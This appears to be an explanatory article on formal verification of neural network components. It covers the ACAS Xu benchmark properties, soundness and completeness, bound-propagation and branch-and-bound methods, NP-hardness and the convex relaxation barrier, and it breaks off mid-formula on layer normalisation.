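# Formal verification of neural network components: dependence on architecture, limits of scale, and the effort it takes in industry

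## What it means to verify a neural network component

Neural network verification means proving mathematically how a trained network behaves on every input in some range, including inputs nobody has tried. A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. Most of the interest is in neural network components, which are trained networks that do one job inside a larger engineered system. One example is a network that chooses manoeuvres for an aircraft, where a rare wrong output can do physical harm.

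The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, related to the equipment that all large commercial aircraft must carry. Its developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. That is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained neural networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) then proved several statements about a prototype of these networks, and nearly every verifier since has started from the same test case.

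### The network as a function

A feed-forward network takes in a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, with no loops. Each layer multiplies and adds, then applies a simple nonlinear function. If h is the list of numbers that arrives at a layer, the layer computes

h′ = max(0, W h + b)

where W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The function max(0, z) goes by the name ReLU. With one input and one neuron, a layer might compute max(0, 2x + 1), which is flat up to x = −0.5 and rises in a straight line after that. The last layer often leaves out the maximum. Without the nonlinear steps the whole stack would collapse into a single linear map, and verifying it would be easy.

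A network's size can be described by its number of inputs, neurons or parameters. Inputs are the numbers that go in. Neurons are the entries of the intermediate lists, each with one nonlinear step. Parameters are all the entries of the W's and b's, which are set during training. An ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, for a total of 300 neurons. This gives it 13,305 parameters, in line with the 13,000 that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, mistakenly give these networks 300 neurons in every layer, which would mean about 34 times as many parameters.

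Seven quantities describe an encounter in ACAS Xu: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The developers limited the time to nine fixed values and the previous advisory to five, then trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

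### The verification problem

Write the network as a function f. Choose a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The verification problem, as Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues state it in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, is to decide whether

for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

Linear constraints normally define both the input set X and the output set Y, for instance a lower and an upper limit on each input and a comparison between two outputs. Together, the two sets form the property. A single counterexample, meaning an x in X whose output falls outside Y, is enough to refute it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes the problem in terms programmers will recognise, with X as a precondition and Y as a postcondition. A property of this kind constrains only the network's inputs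 and outputs, not how the network computes its answer.

ACAS Xu's Property 3 is a good one to keep in mind. In words: if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". As sets, X contains the encounters in which

- the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away,
- it lies within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead,
- its heading is within about 2.4 degrees of head-on, and
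- the two aircraft fly at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second.

Y contains every list of five scores in which "clear of conflict" is not the lowest. At those speeds the aircraft close on each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so every encounter in X is less than a second from the point where their paths meet. A proof of Property 3 therefore rules out one absurd piece of advice in an extreme situation, but falls far short of proving that ACAS Xu prevents collisions.

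Katz and colleagues defined ten such properties. Their verifier, Reluplex, gave these results:

| Property | What it requires | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the "clear of conflict" score is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 time-outs |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proof, 35 violations |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proofs |
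| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proofs |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proof |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proof |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | time-out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violation |
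| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proof |
| 10 | Intruder far away, in a different network and region from Property 6: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proof |

The two properties with violations had them for different reasons. For Property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. This was a real defect that had also appeared in simulation and required retraining. The 35 violations of Property 2 came from the networks' strong tendency to repeat the previous advisory, which Katz and colleagues describe as acceptable behaviour, so the property itself was wrong.

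Verification has become much faster since Reluplex, which took nearly eight hours in total to prove Property 3 on 42 networks. VNN-COMP, the yearly competition of verifiers, now runs the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. This makes 186 tasks, each with a limit of 116 seconds. In 2026, three tools each solved all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47.

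### Local robustness

Most networks have no counterpart to "directly ahead". Nobody can define the set of all pictures of pedestrians as limits on pixel values. But one can take a single picture that the network classifies correctly and check whether the label stays the same under every small change to the picture. This property is called local robustness, and checking it is the verification problem with a particular choice of X and Y.

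Let a be the given input, with m entries, and let k be the label that the network assigns to it. Measure the distance between a and another input x by the largest change to any one entry:

‖x − a‖∞ = max(|x₁ − a₁|, …, |xₘ − aₘ|)

Now fix a perturbation radius ε and set

X = {x : ‖x − a‖∞ ≤ ε} and Y = {y : yₖ > yⱼ for every j ≠ k}.

X is a box centred on the input a, with sides of length 2ε. Y is the set of outputs in which label k still has the highest score. For networks that output a quantity instead of a label, the property usually requires the output to change by no more than some small δ.

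*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) uses the example of a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit, with 784 pixels whose values run from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.1, each pixel's value may change by up to 0.1, independently of the others. The resulting box of allowed images contains slightly brighter and darker versions of the digit, as well as versions with any pattern of faint speckle. It does not contain the digit rotated by a few degrees, because rotation changes some pixels by much more than 0.1.

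Katz and colleagues also tried this on one ACAS Xu network, using five arbitrary points and five radii. At the first point, Reluplex found a counterexample at radius 0.05 and proved there was none at 0.025, so the largest safe radius there is between the two. At the fifth point, it took about four hours to prove that there was no counterexample even at 0.1, the largest radius they tried.

A proof of local robustness for one picture does not extend to other pictures. The proof can also succeed when the network mislabels the original picture. Global robustness is a stronger guarantee that covers all inputs, but Katz and colleagues could prove it only for small networks.

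### Three verdicts

A verifier returns "proved", "violated" or "unknown". Many tools print "unsat" for "proved" and "sat" for "violated", because the solver checks whether a counterexample exists. "Unknown" covers runs where the method stops without an answer and, for practical purposes, runs that hit the time limit.

Anyone can check a "violated" verdict by running the network on the counterexample. A "proved" verdict covers infinitely many inputs and has no such quick check, so the user has to trust the tool. The competition rules reflect this by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one. When tools disagree, the one that reported a violation has to produce a counterexample that works.

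Soundness and completeness describe how far a verifier can be trusted, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) treats them as the most important way to classify verification methods from a safety perspective. A verifier is sound if it never reports "proved" for a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always reports "proved" or "violated". Some definitions of soundness are slightly stricter. The one in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires every reported counterexample to be genuine.

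SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, is sound but incomplete. It first searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes a region guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce on X. The property holds if that region lies entirely inside Y. Otherwise, the network may violate the property or the estimate may be too loose, so SuperSimple returns "unknown". On ACAS Xu it proved 54 of the 139 true properties and found 38 of the 47 violations, with no wrong answers.

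SobolBox, from the same competition, reports results without this guarantee. It samples the network at many points, searches for extreme outputs, and reports "proved" if none of them breaks the property. On ACAS Xu it reported "proved" 115 times, more than twice as often as SuperSimple, and the organisers found no errors. But its developer calls these verdicts unsound, because a point it didn't test could still produce a worse output. The organisers penalised two of its answers on a set of image-generating networks.

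Both terms apply primarily to the algorithm. The program that implements it can still have bugs or rounding errors, and across the whole main track the organisers counted 14 of SuperSimple's results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Completeness also doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will finish within a given time. Reluplex is complete in theory, but it ran out of time on Property 7.

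### Testing, attacks and ordinary code

Testing runs the network on a finite number of inputs. Earlier certification work on the collision avoidance system used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a grid of 1.5 million points in five dimensions has only about 17 values along each dimension. The region covered by Property 3 is roughly one forty-millionth of the networks' intended input range, so 1.5 million points drawn evenly from that range would most likely miss it. Testers do far better when they target dangerous encounters, but they still cannot rule out a fault between two test points, as a proof can.

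An adversarial attack is a more targeted kind of test. The usual method, projected gradient descent, starts from an input in X and repeatedly shifts it in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation, while keeping it within X. Attacks find counterexamples fast, and many verifiers run one before trying harder methods. If an attack finds no counterexample, the property may hold or the attack may have searched in the wrong place. The α,β-CROWN team, whose tool won in 2026, built a benchmark of networks with planted counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss, so a result of "proved" on any of these networks reveals an error in the verifier.

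Formal proof is routine for ordinary software, at least in aviation. Urban and Miné describe Astrée, a tool that checks aircraft control software of a few million lines for run-time errors such as invalid memory access, with very few false alarms. Programmers wrote that software to meet stated requirements, and an engineer can read the purpose of each line. A neural network is a table of weights whose individual purposes an engineer cannot read, and often no full statement of its task exists. As Albarghouthi points out, people use deep learning for image recognition precisely because they cannot define mathematically what recognising a cat consists of. A verifier therefore cannot show that such a network is correct, only that it has particular desirable properties that someone has thought of.

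Neural networks are in one respect easier to verify than ordinary programs. No tool can decide for every ordinary program whether it is correct, in part because its loops may run for an unpredictable number of steps. A feed-forward network always performs the same fixed sequence of operations, and complete verifiers exist for ReLU networks, though they can take impractically long in the worst case.

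### An unusually convenient case

ACAS Xu suits verification better than most networks do. Its five inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can express a requirement about aircraft as ranges of input values that cover a whole class of real encounters. For image networks, the ranges usually cover only small changes to one image. ACAS Xu also came with a lookup table of the intended behaviour, so its developers could tell that the violation of Property 8 was a defect. Finally, its networks are small and contain only fully connected layers and ReLUs.

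Few industrial components resemble ACAS Xu. One of the two Boeing systems that Kouvaros and colleagues studied classifies camera images with 195,075 input values, using a network of roughly 100,000 neurons. They call scalability the biggest challenge for industrial use, where networks often have hundreds of thousands or even millions of parameters. Specifying what to verify is probably another obstacle, since a camera image lacks the physical meaning that made Property 3 easy to write down. The 2026 results leave little doubt that verifiers can handle ACAS Xu, but it is still unclear whether tools that work on such networks will also work on the components that industry builds.

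## How verifiers compute a proof, and why exact answers can take exponential time

Whether a verifier can handle a larger component depends mostly on how it computes its proofs. Nearly all current tools first enclose the network's possible outputs in a region that is easy to compute. If that region is too large to determine whether the property holds, they split the problem into cases and enclose each case separately. Enclosing takes little computation but is imprecise. Splitting recovers the precision, but the number of cases can double with every split. A network with two neurons is enough to show both operations.

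### A network with two neurons

The network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5. It holds because the largest possible output is 2. When both neurons are positive, x₂ cancels and y = 2x₁. When only one is positive, y equals x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂. None of these can exceed 2. Checking every case this way is infeasible with thousands of neurons, so verifiers first try a method that needs less computation. Below, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ are the inputs to the two ReLUs.

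### Interval bounds

The cheapest method computes a lowest and a highest value for every neuron, layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer lie between l and u, its weighted sums lie between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. ReLU never decreases, so the method applies it to both ends of each interval. In the example, z₁ and z₂ both lie in [−2, 2], h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 2], and y lies in [0, 4]. Since 4 is more than 2.5, the verdict is "unknown".

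The interval method loses precision in the last addition. h₁ can reach 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ can reach 2 only when x₂ is −1. The method does not track that the two neurons share their inputs, so it adds two maxima that cannot occur together.

Such losses grow quickly with depth. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) had to use intervals instead of a more precise method in some intermediate layers, and measured the effect on digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer. The output bounds moved by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one, where they were still valid but too loose to prove anything.

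### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope does keep track of shared inputs, because it expresses every value in the network as a centre plus multiples of a common set of symbols, each ranging over [−1, 1]. In the example, x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, so z₁ = e₁ + e₂ and z₂ = e₁ − e₂. Sums and multiplications by weights are exact in this form.

ReLU is not, because its graph bends at zero. If a neuron's input ranges from a negative l to a positive u, the zonotope encloses the bend in a sloping band. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, give the formula

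h = s·z + t/2 + (t/2)·e, with s = u/(u − l) and t = −lu/(u − l),

where e is a new symbol that accounts for the width of the band. With l = −2 and u = 2, s is ½ and t is 1, so

h₁ = ½(e₁ + e₂) + ½ + ½e₃

h₂ = ½(e₁ − e₂) + ½ + ½e₄

y = e₁ + 1 + ½e₃ + ½e₄

The symbol e₂ has cancelled, and y now lies in [−1, 3]. The upper bound has improved from 4 to 3, which is still too high. The lower bound has worsened from 0 to −1, because the band includes negative values, which ReLU never outputs. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA, therefore runs both intervals and zonotopes and intersects the results, which gives [0, 3] here. It also merges symbols when there are too many, because each ReLU whose input range crosses zero adds one, and each operation needs more computation as the number of symbols grows.

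Star sets add linear constraints on the symbols. The constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z cut away the part of the band that lies below the ReLU graph and leave a triangle. Finding the largest value of y now requires solving a linear program, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The tools NNV and nnenum use star sets, and nnenum switches between them and zonotopes, which are faster to compute, depending on how hard the current subproblem is. For the example, the triangle gives [0, 3] again, which corrects the lower bound but leaves the upper bound unchanged.

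### Linear bound propagation

CROWN and DeepPoly, two closely related methods, bound each ReLU by one straight line from above and one from below. The upper line runs through the two ends of the graph:

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the example, this is (z + 2)/2 for both neurons. The method then works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron by its line until only the inputs are left:

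y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

This matches the zonotope's bound, since the upper edge of the band is the same line. The lower edge of a zonotope's band must be parallel to the upper edge, while CROWN and DeepPoly can use λz as the lower bound for any slope λ between 0 and 1. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) credit this freedom for the better results of CROWN and DeepPoly.

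α-CROWN goes a step further and treats every slope as a number to optimise. Suppose the property were y ≥ −0.5. The lower lines give

y ≥ λ₁(x₁ + x₂) + λ₂(x₁ − x₂),

and the smallest value of the right-hand side over the input region is minus twice the larger slope. The zonotope's slope of ½ gives y ≥ −1, which is not enough. Gradient ascent, the same kind of procedure that trains networks, pushes both slopes to 0 and gives y ≥ 0. Every slope between 0 and 1 yields a valid bound, so the optimiser can stop at any moment without endangering soundness.

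The slopes of the lower lines do not affect the bound for the original property, y ≤ 2.5, because both neurons enter y with positive weights and only their upper lines count. In a deeper network, negative weights turn lower lines into upper bounds in later layers, so the slopes matter for nearly every property.

### Splitting into cases

Verifiers use branch and bound for the cases that the relaxation cannot decide. The verifier picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign and splits the problem in two, one for each sign. The ReLU is linear in each subproblem, so it needs no relaxation there.

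| Case | h₁ | h₂ | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≤ 0 | 0 | at most 2 | 2, proved |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | at most (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 | 3, split again |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 2, proved |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 2, proved |

Two neurons allow four combinations of signs, but three cases are enough to settle the property because the bound for z₁ ≤ 0 covers two combinations at once. In a network with hundreds of neurons, nearly all of the reduction in computation comes from settling cases like this without splitting them further, which is why people put so much work into tighter bounds.

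A verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting the range of x₁ at 0 and at 0.5 gives three smaller boxes, and recomputing the lines in each gives upper bounds of about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4, which also proves the property. Input splitting suits networks like ACAS Xu, which have only a few inputs. In an image network with thousands of pixels, halving the range of one pixel barely tightens the bounds.

Each case also comes with a constraint that the verifier would like to exploit. In the last row of the table, y = 2x₁, and over the whole box that could be as low as −2. But in this case z₁ and z₂ are not negative, so x₁ isn't either, and the true minimum is 0. Earlier tools solved a linear program in every case to use such facts. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to include them in bound propagation. For any β₁, β₂ ≥ 0,

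y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂)

holds throughout the case, because the subtracted terms are never negative there. With both β's at 0 the bound is −2, and with both at 1 it is exactly 0. As with α-CROWN's slopes, every permitted value is safe and gradient ascent looks for good ones.

The gain is mostly in speed. Bound propagation consists of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases at once, whereas linear programs are hard to solve in large batches. Wang and colleagues report speedups of up to three orders of magnitude over branch and bound with linear programs. Their method is now part of α,β-CROWN.

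The order in which the verifier checks cases also matters, at least when the property is false. When a bound fails to prove the property, the verifier can run the network on the input where the relaxation looks worst. If that input really violates the property, the search is over. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that starts with the cases that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. On 690 problems with five image classifiers, the speedups reached 25 times for handwritten digits and 80 times for small colour photographs, chiefly on false properties. The order helps much less when the property is true, because the verifier has to close every case anyway.

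### Exact encodings

The dominant approach today is branch and bound, using bounds that are fast to compute. Earlier verifiers passed the whole network to a constraint solver in one of two ways, and current tools still include both.

A mixed-integer program allows some variables to take only whole values. Each ReLU whose input can have either sign gets a variable a that must be 0 or 1, along with four constraints:

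h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

The constraints force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. The solver then maximises y, and in the example it finds 2.

If a can also be a fraction, the four constraints describe the same triangle that star sets use. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, setting both a's to ¾ allows h₁ = h₂ = 1.5 and therefore y = 3. Integer solvers start from this fractional version and then branch on the a's, which is equivalent to splitting on the signs of z₁ and z₂.

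The encoding needs a finite l and u for every neuron, and the closer they are, the smaller the triangle. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN therefore tightens l and u with α-CROWN before it applies mixed-integer programming, which it uses for smaller networks. PyRAT has a related option, the hybrid zonotope, which represents a ReLU network exactly with symbols that can only be −1 or 1. This option relies on an integer solver for the hard part of the computation and so far works only for small networks.

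Reluplex, the verifier from the 2017 ACAS Xu study, instead extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints that adjusts a trial solution until it violates none of them. Reluplex stores each neuron's input and output as separate variables, z and h, and lets the trial solution temporarily break the rule h = max(0, z). When searching for a counterexample with y above 2.5, it might try x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and h₁ = h₂ = 1.3. These values satisfy all the linear constraints, but both neurons are wrong, since each should output 1. Reluplex repairs one of them, which may violate another constraint, and continues. It splits on the sign of a neuron's input only after repairing that neuron five times.

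This lazy splitting avoided many cases. Reluplex also tightens the bounds on its variables as it searches, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons fixed the signs of all the rest. They compared it with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks. Gurobi answered three within about a second each and reached the four-hour time limit on the other five. They saw from its logs that it succeeded only where it needed no case splits. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

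Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, still allows ReLU constraints to be violated during its search, but its second version measures the total violation and tries to reduce it to zero. The other idea that lasted from Reluplex is conflict analysis. If Reluplex is eight splits deep and finds a contradiction that the fifth split caused, it can undo splits eight, seven and six without exploring their alternatives.

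NeuralSAT turns such contradictions into permanent rules. Suppose x₁ could only range from −1 to −0.1. Then z₁ and z₂ could not both be positive, because their sum, 2x₁, would be negative. Once a solver has recorded this, it can skip every case where both are positive. In a network with a hundred other neurons, this rule would eliminate a quarter of all sign patterns.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

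None of these methods escapes exponential time in the worst case, and there is a good reason to think that none can. Katz and colleagues showed that a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, a classic hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU evaluates this clause:

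c = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃))

If at least one of the clause's three literals is true, the maximum is 0 and c = 1. If all three are false, c = 0. A network that adds up the values of c for m clauses outputs m exactly when all m clauses are true.

A network's inputs can be fractions, however, and x₁ = x₂ = ½ with x₃ = 1 would also give c = 1, although neither variable is properly true. The encoding therefore needs a second output for every input:

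r = x − max(0, 2x − 1)

r equals x up to x = ½ and 1 − x beyond that, so between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends. The property to verify is "no input makes every r equal to 0 and the sum of the clauses equal to m". The counterexamples to this property are exactly the solutions of the formula. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve 3-SAT fast, and with it every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Almost no one in the field believes this is possible.

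The original proof had an error at this step, although the theorem still holds. Katz and colleagues tried to force the inputs towards 0 or 1 by requiring max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that every x between 0 and 1 meets this requirement when ε is at most ½. Their replacement is the function r with the opposite sign. They also filled a gap in the argument that counterexamples are easy to check, which requires a counterexample whose numbers aren't too long to write down.

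Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. If the property is true, there may be no certificate as short as a counterexample would be, so the proof can be exponentially large.

Restricting the network or the property doesn't help much. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem stays hard with one hidden layer and one output, and also when all weights and biases come from a set of three values. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extended the result for one hidden layer to any fixed output limit and any input region with some volume.

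Having few inputs makes a network easier to verify, but only up to a point. A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces and is linear on each, so a verifier could in principle list the pieces and check them one at a time. With d inputs and k hidden layers of n neurons, there are at most about n^(kd) pieces. For an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, this bound is about 10⁵¹. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that no general method can do substantially better than listing the pieces, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

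### What hardness means for a trained network

The theorems concern the worst possible network, and Reluplex needed far fewer than 10⁵¹ splits on the actual ACAS Xu networks. It proved Property 3 with 52,080 splits over 42 networks, or about 1,240 per network. Property 6 was much harder, taking 548,496 splits and 50 hours on a single network.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) rules out a guarantee that exact verification is fast on average once a little random noise is added to a network's weights. The simplex method has such a guarantee, although it can take exponential time on contrived problems without noise. The proof starts from formulas that are either fully satisfiable or leave at least a tenth of their clauses unsatisfied under every assignment. The difference between the two outcomes grows with the number of clauses, and noise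 of about 0.0005 on every weight is too small to erase it. Soltanalian explicitly makes no claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Why verification often works in practice therefore remains an open question, but the result rules out the explanation that hard cases need exactly aligned weights and that the slight randomness of real weights removes them.

The worst-case difficulty of an exact proof depends mainly on how many ReLUs are unstable, rather than on the size of the network. A ReLU is stable on a region if its input keeps the same sign throughout, and unstable if the input can be negative or positive. A stable ReLU is linear on the region, so it adds almost no work. With k unstable neurons, a verifier has to consider at most 2ᵏ sign patterns, each of which gives a linear program that it can solve quickly. If k is 0, a single pass gives the exact answer, however many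 neurons the network has.

Whether a neuron is stable depends on the input region as well as the network. If we keep the example's weights but limit x₁ to between 0.8 and 1 and x₂ to between −0.1 and 0.1, then z₁ and z₂ both lie between 0.7 and 1.1. Both neurons are now stable, y equals 2x₁, and intervals alone prove y ≤ 2.5. A verifier with loose bounds can still treat a stable neuron as unstable, which adds an unnecessary choice between active and inactive.

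Salman and colleagues provide a good test of this, although they did not design it as one. They ran an exact mixed-integer solver, with a one-hour time limit, on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The solver left about 3% of the test images undecided at a perturbation radius of 0.02, 28% at 0.03 and 41% at 0.05, although the network's size stayed the same. On a network of the same shape trained with a method designed to make proofs easier, the solver finished every image, even at a radius of 0.4. The most plausible reason for both results is the number of unstable neurons, which rises with the radius and which such training tends to reduce.

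The number of neurons in a component is a poor predictor of how long verification will take. The number of unstable neurons, k, is a better predictor but still overstates the difficulty, since 2ᵏ is only an upper limit on the number of cases to check. Some unstable neurons hardly affect the property, and fixing the sign of one often determines the signs of others, as it did for Reluplex.

### The convex relaxation barrier

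A tight enough relaxation would avoid the time spent on splitting. However, the triangle is already the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of a ReLU between l and u. A method that relaxes each neuron separately, using only the bounds l and u on its input, can therefore do no better than solve the linear program with all the triangles in it. For the example, the answer to that program is 3, which is why none of the methods so far got below 3 without a split.

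Salman and colleagues proved that this limit applies to a family of methods, including CROWN, DeepPoly, zonotopes and several methods that had looked different because they worked on the dual problem. They named it the convex relaxation barrier. To find out whether it matters in practice, they used a cluster of 1,000 machines to compute the best possible relaxation exactly, solving linear programs for every neuron. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time.

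The table gives results for digit classifiers with 200 neurons each. Robust error is the share of test images for which some change within the radius leads to a wrong label. The exact solver gives a range for this error where it ran out of time, and the relaxations give only an upper limit.

| Training | Radius | Exact solver | Best single-neuron relaxation | Fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
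| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For easier proofs | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the first two rows, the best relaxation improves on the fast one by about ten percentage points but still falls far short of the exact solver. On the network trained on adversarial examples, at least 27% of the images could be settled by the exact solver but not by any method subject to the barrier. In the last row, the barrier makes little difference. Developers can largely avoid it if they are free to choose the training method, but not if they have to verify a finished network.

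The barrier holds only for methods that treat each neuron's input as a single interval. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time, but takes account of the separate inputs that make up z. In the example, h₁ is at most 1 + x₂ because x₁ is at most 1, and h₂ is at most 1 − x₂ for the same reason. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, the exact answer, without any splits. The method does not work this well on real networks, but its fast version still proved more than the strongest possible method subject to the barrier.

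Multi-neuron relaxations instead describe several neurons jointly. The triangles allow h₁ = h₂ = 1.5 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, since each value is possible for its own neuron. Considered together, the two neurons satisfy

h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1,

which excludes that point and again gives y ≤ 2. Methods such as k-ReLU and PRIMA compute constraints of this kind for small groups of neurons. The groups have to stay small, because, as *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification* notes, the number of constraints in k-ReLU grows exponentially with the size of the group.

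An inequality like this one, which every real output satisfies but some relaxed points violate, is called a cutting plane. Integer solvers have used cutting planes for decades, and α,β-CROWN now uses them too. Its GCP-CROWN component includes them in bound propagation, so a graphics processor can handle them with the rest of the bound computation. BICCOS, a later addition, derives new cutting planes from the search. When the search finds that a combination of signs is impossible or already settled, BICCOS turns that result into an inequality that tightens the bounds in the remaining cases, much as NeuralSAT turns a contradiction into a rule.

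These techniques make the search tree smaller, sometimes small enough to search within the time limit, but the worst case is still exponential. The bounds they tighten also depend on a good relaxation for each operation in the network, such as the triangle relaxation for ReLU.

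## What it means for a tool to support an architecture

The triangle relaxation works only for ReLU. Many networks also contain pooling, normalisation, S-shaped curves or multiplications between variables, and a verifier needs separate mathematics for each. When developers say that a tool supports an architecture, they may mean any of these:

- the tool can read the network file and run every operation in it,
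- it has a sound bound for every operation, or
- its bounds are tight enough to prove something useful.

Reading is the easiest of these, but new tools still have trouble with it. Agate, an early-stage verifier in the 2026 competition, could not process operations whose output size depends on the input, and its parser could not handle strict inequalities. SobolBox only samples the network, so it makes no assumptions about the architecture, but it does not compute sound bounds.

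Most of the difficulty is in computing tight bounds. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) compared their verifier NNV with AIVL, the verification library from MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB. AIVL reads the ACAS Xu networks and computes sound interval bounds for them, but it proved none of 40 instances of Properties 3 and 4. NNV proved 19 of them using approximate star sets. Both tools also support convolutional networks, which apply the same small table of weights at every position in an image. On 30 instances with these networks, both tools found counterexamples but neither proved any instance.

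### One bound per operation

Operations that only add values and multiply them by fixed weights need no relaxation. These include fully connected layers, convolutional layers and average pooling. They also include residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and batch normalisation, which rescales values by constants fixed during training.

Max-pooling keeps the largest of several values. It reduces exactly to ReLU, since

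max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b),

so a pool of four values costs three ReLUs, each of which may be unstable.

Sigmoid and tanh are smooth S-shaped curves. A verifier can enclose them between two straight lines, as it does with ReLU, but splitting on the sign of the input does not give an exact answer as it does for ReLU. If the input to a tanh ranges from −2 to 2, a split at zero leaves two curved halves. On the right half, the curve rises up to 0.28 above the straight line between its ends. Further splits shrink this gap but never close it. α,β-CROWN includes a component called GenBaB for branching on such functions.

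Binarised networks restrict weights, activations or both to −1 and 1, which saves memory and energy. Binary weights don't make verification harder, because they are fixed numbers like any other weights. Binary activations come from the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. If a neuron's input lies between −0.001 and 0.001, the output of a ReLU can vary by only 0.001, but the output of the sign function can still be −1 or 1. Tighter input bounds don't help much until they exclude zero. The competition includes three binarised networks that recognise traffic signs, with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters each.

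Layer normalisation is standard in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. For each entry x of a vector, it computes

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β,

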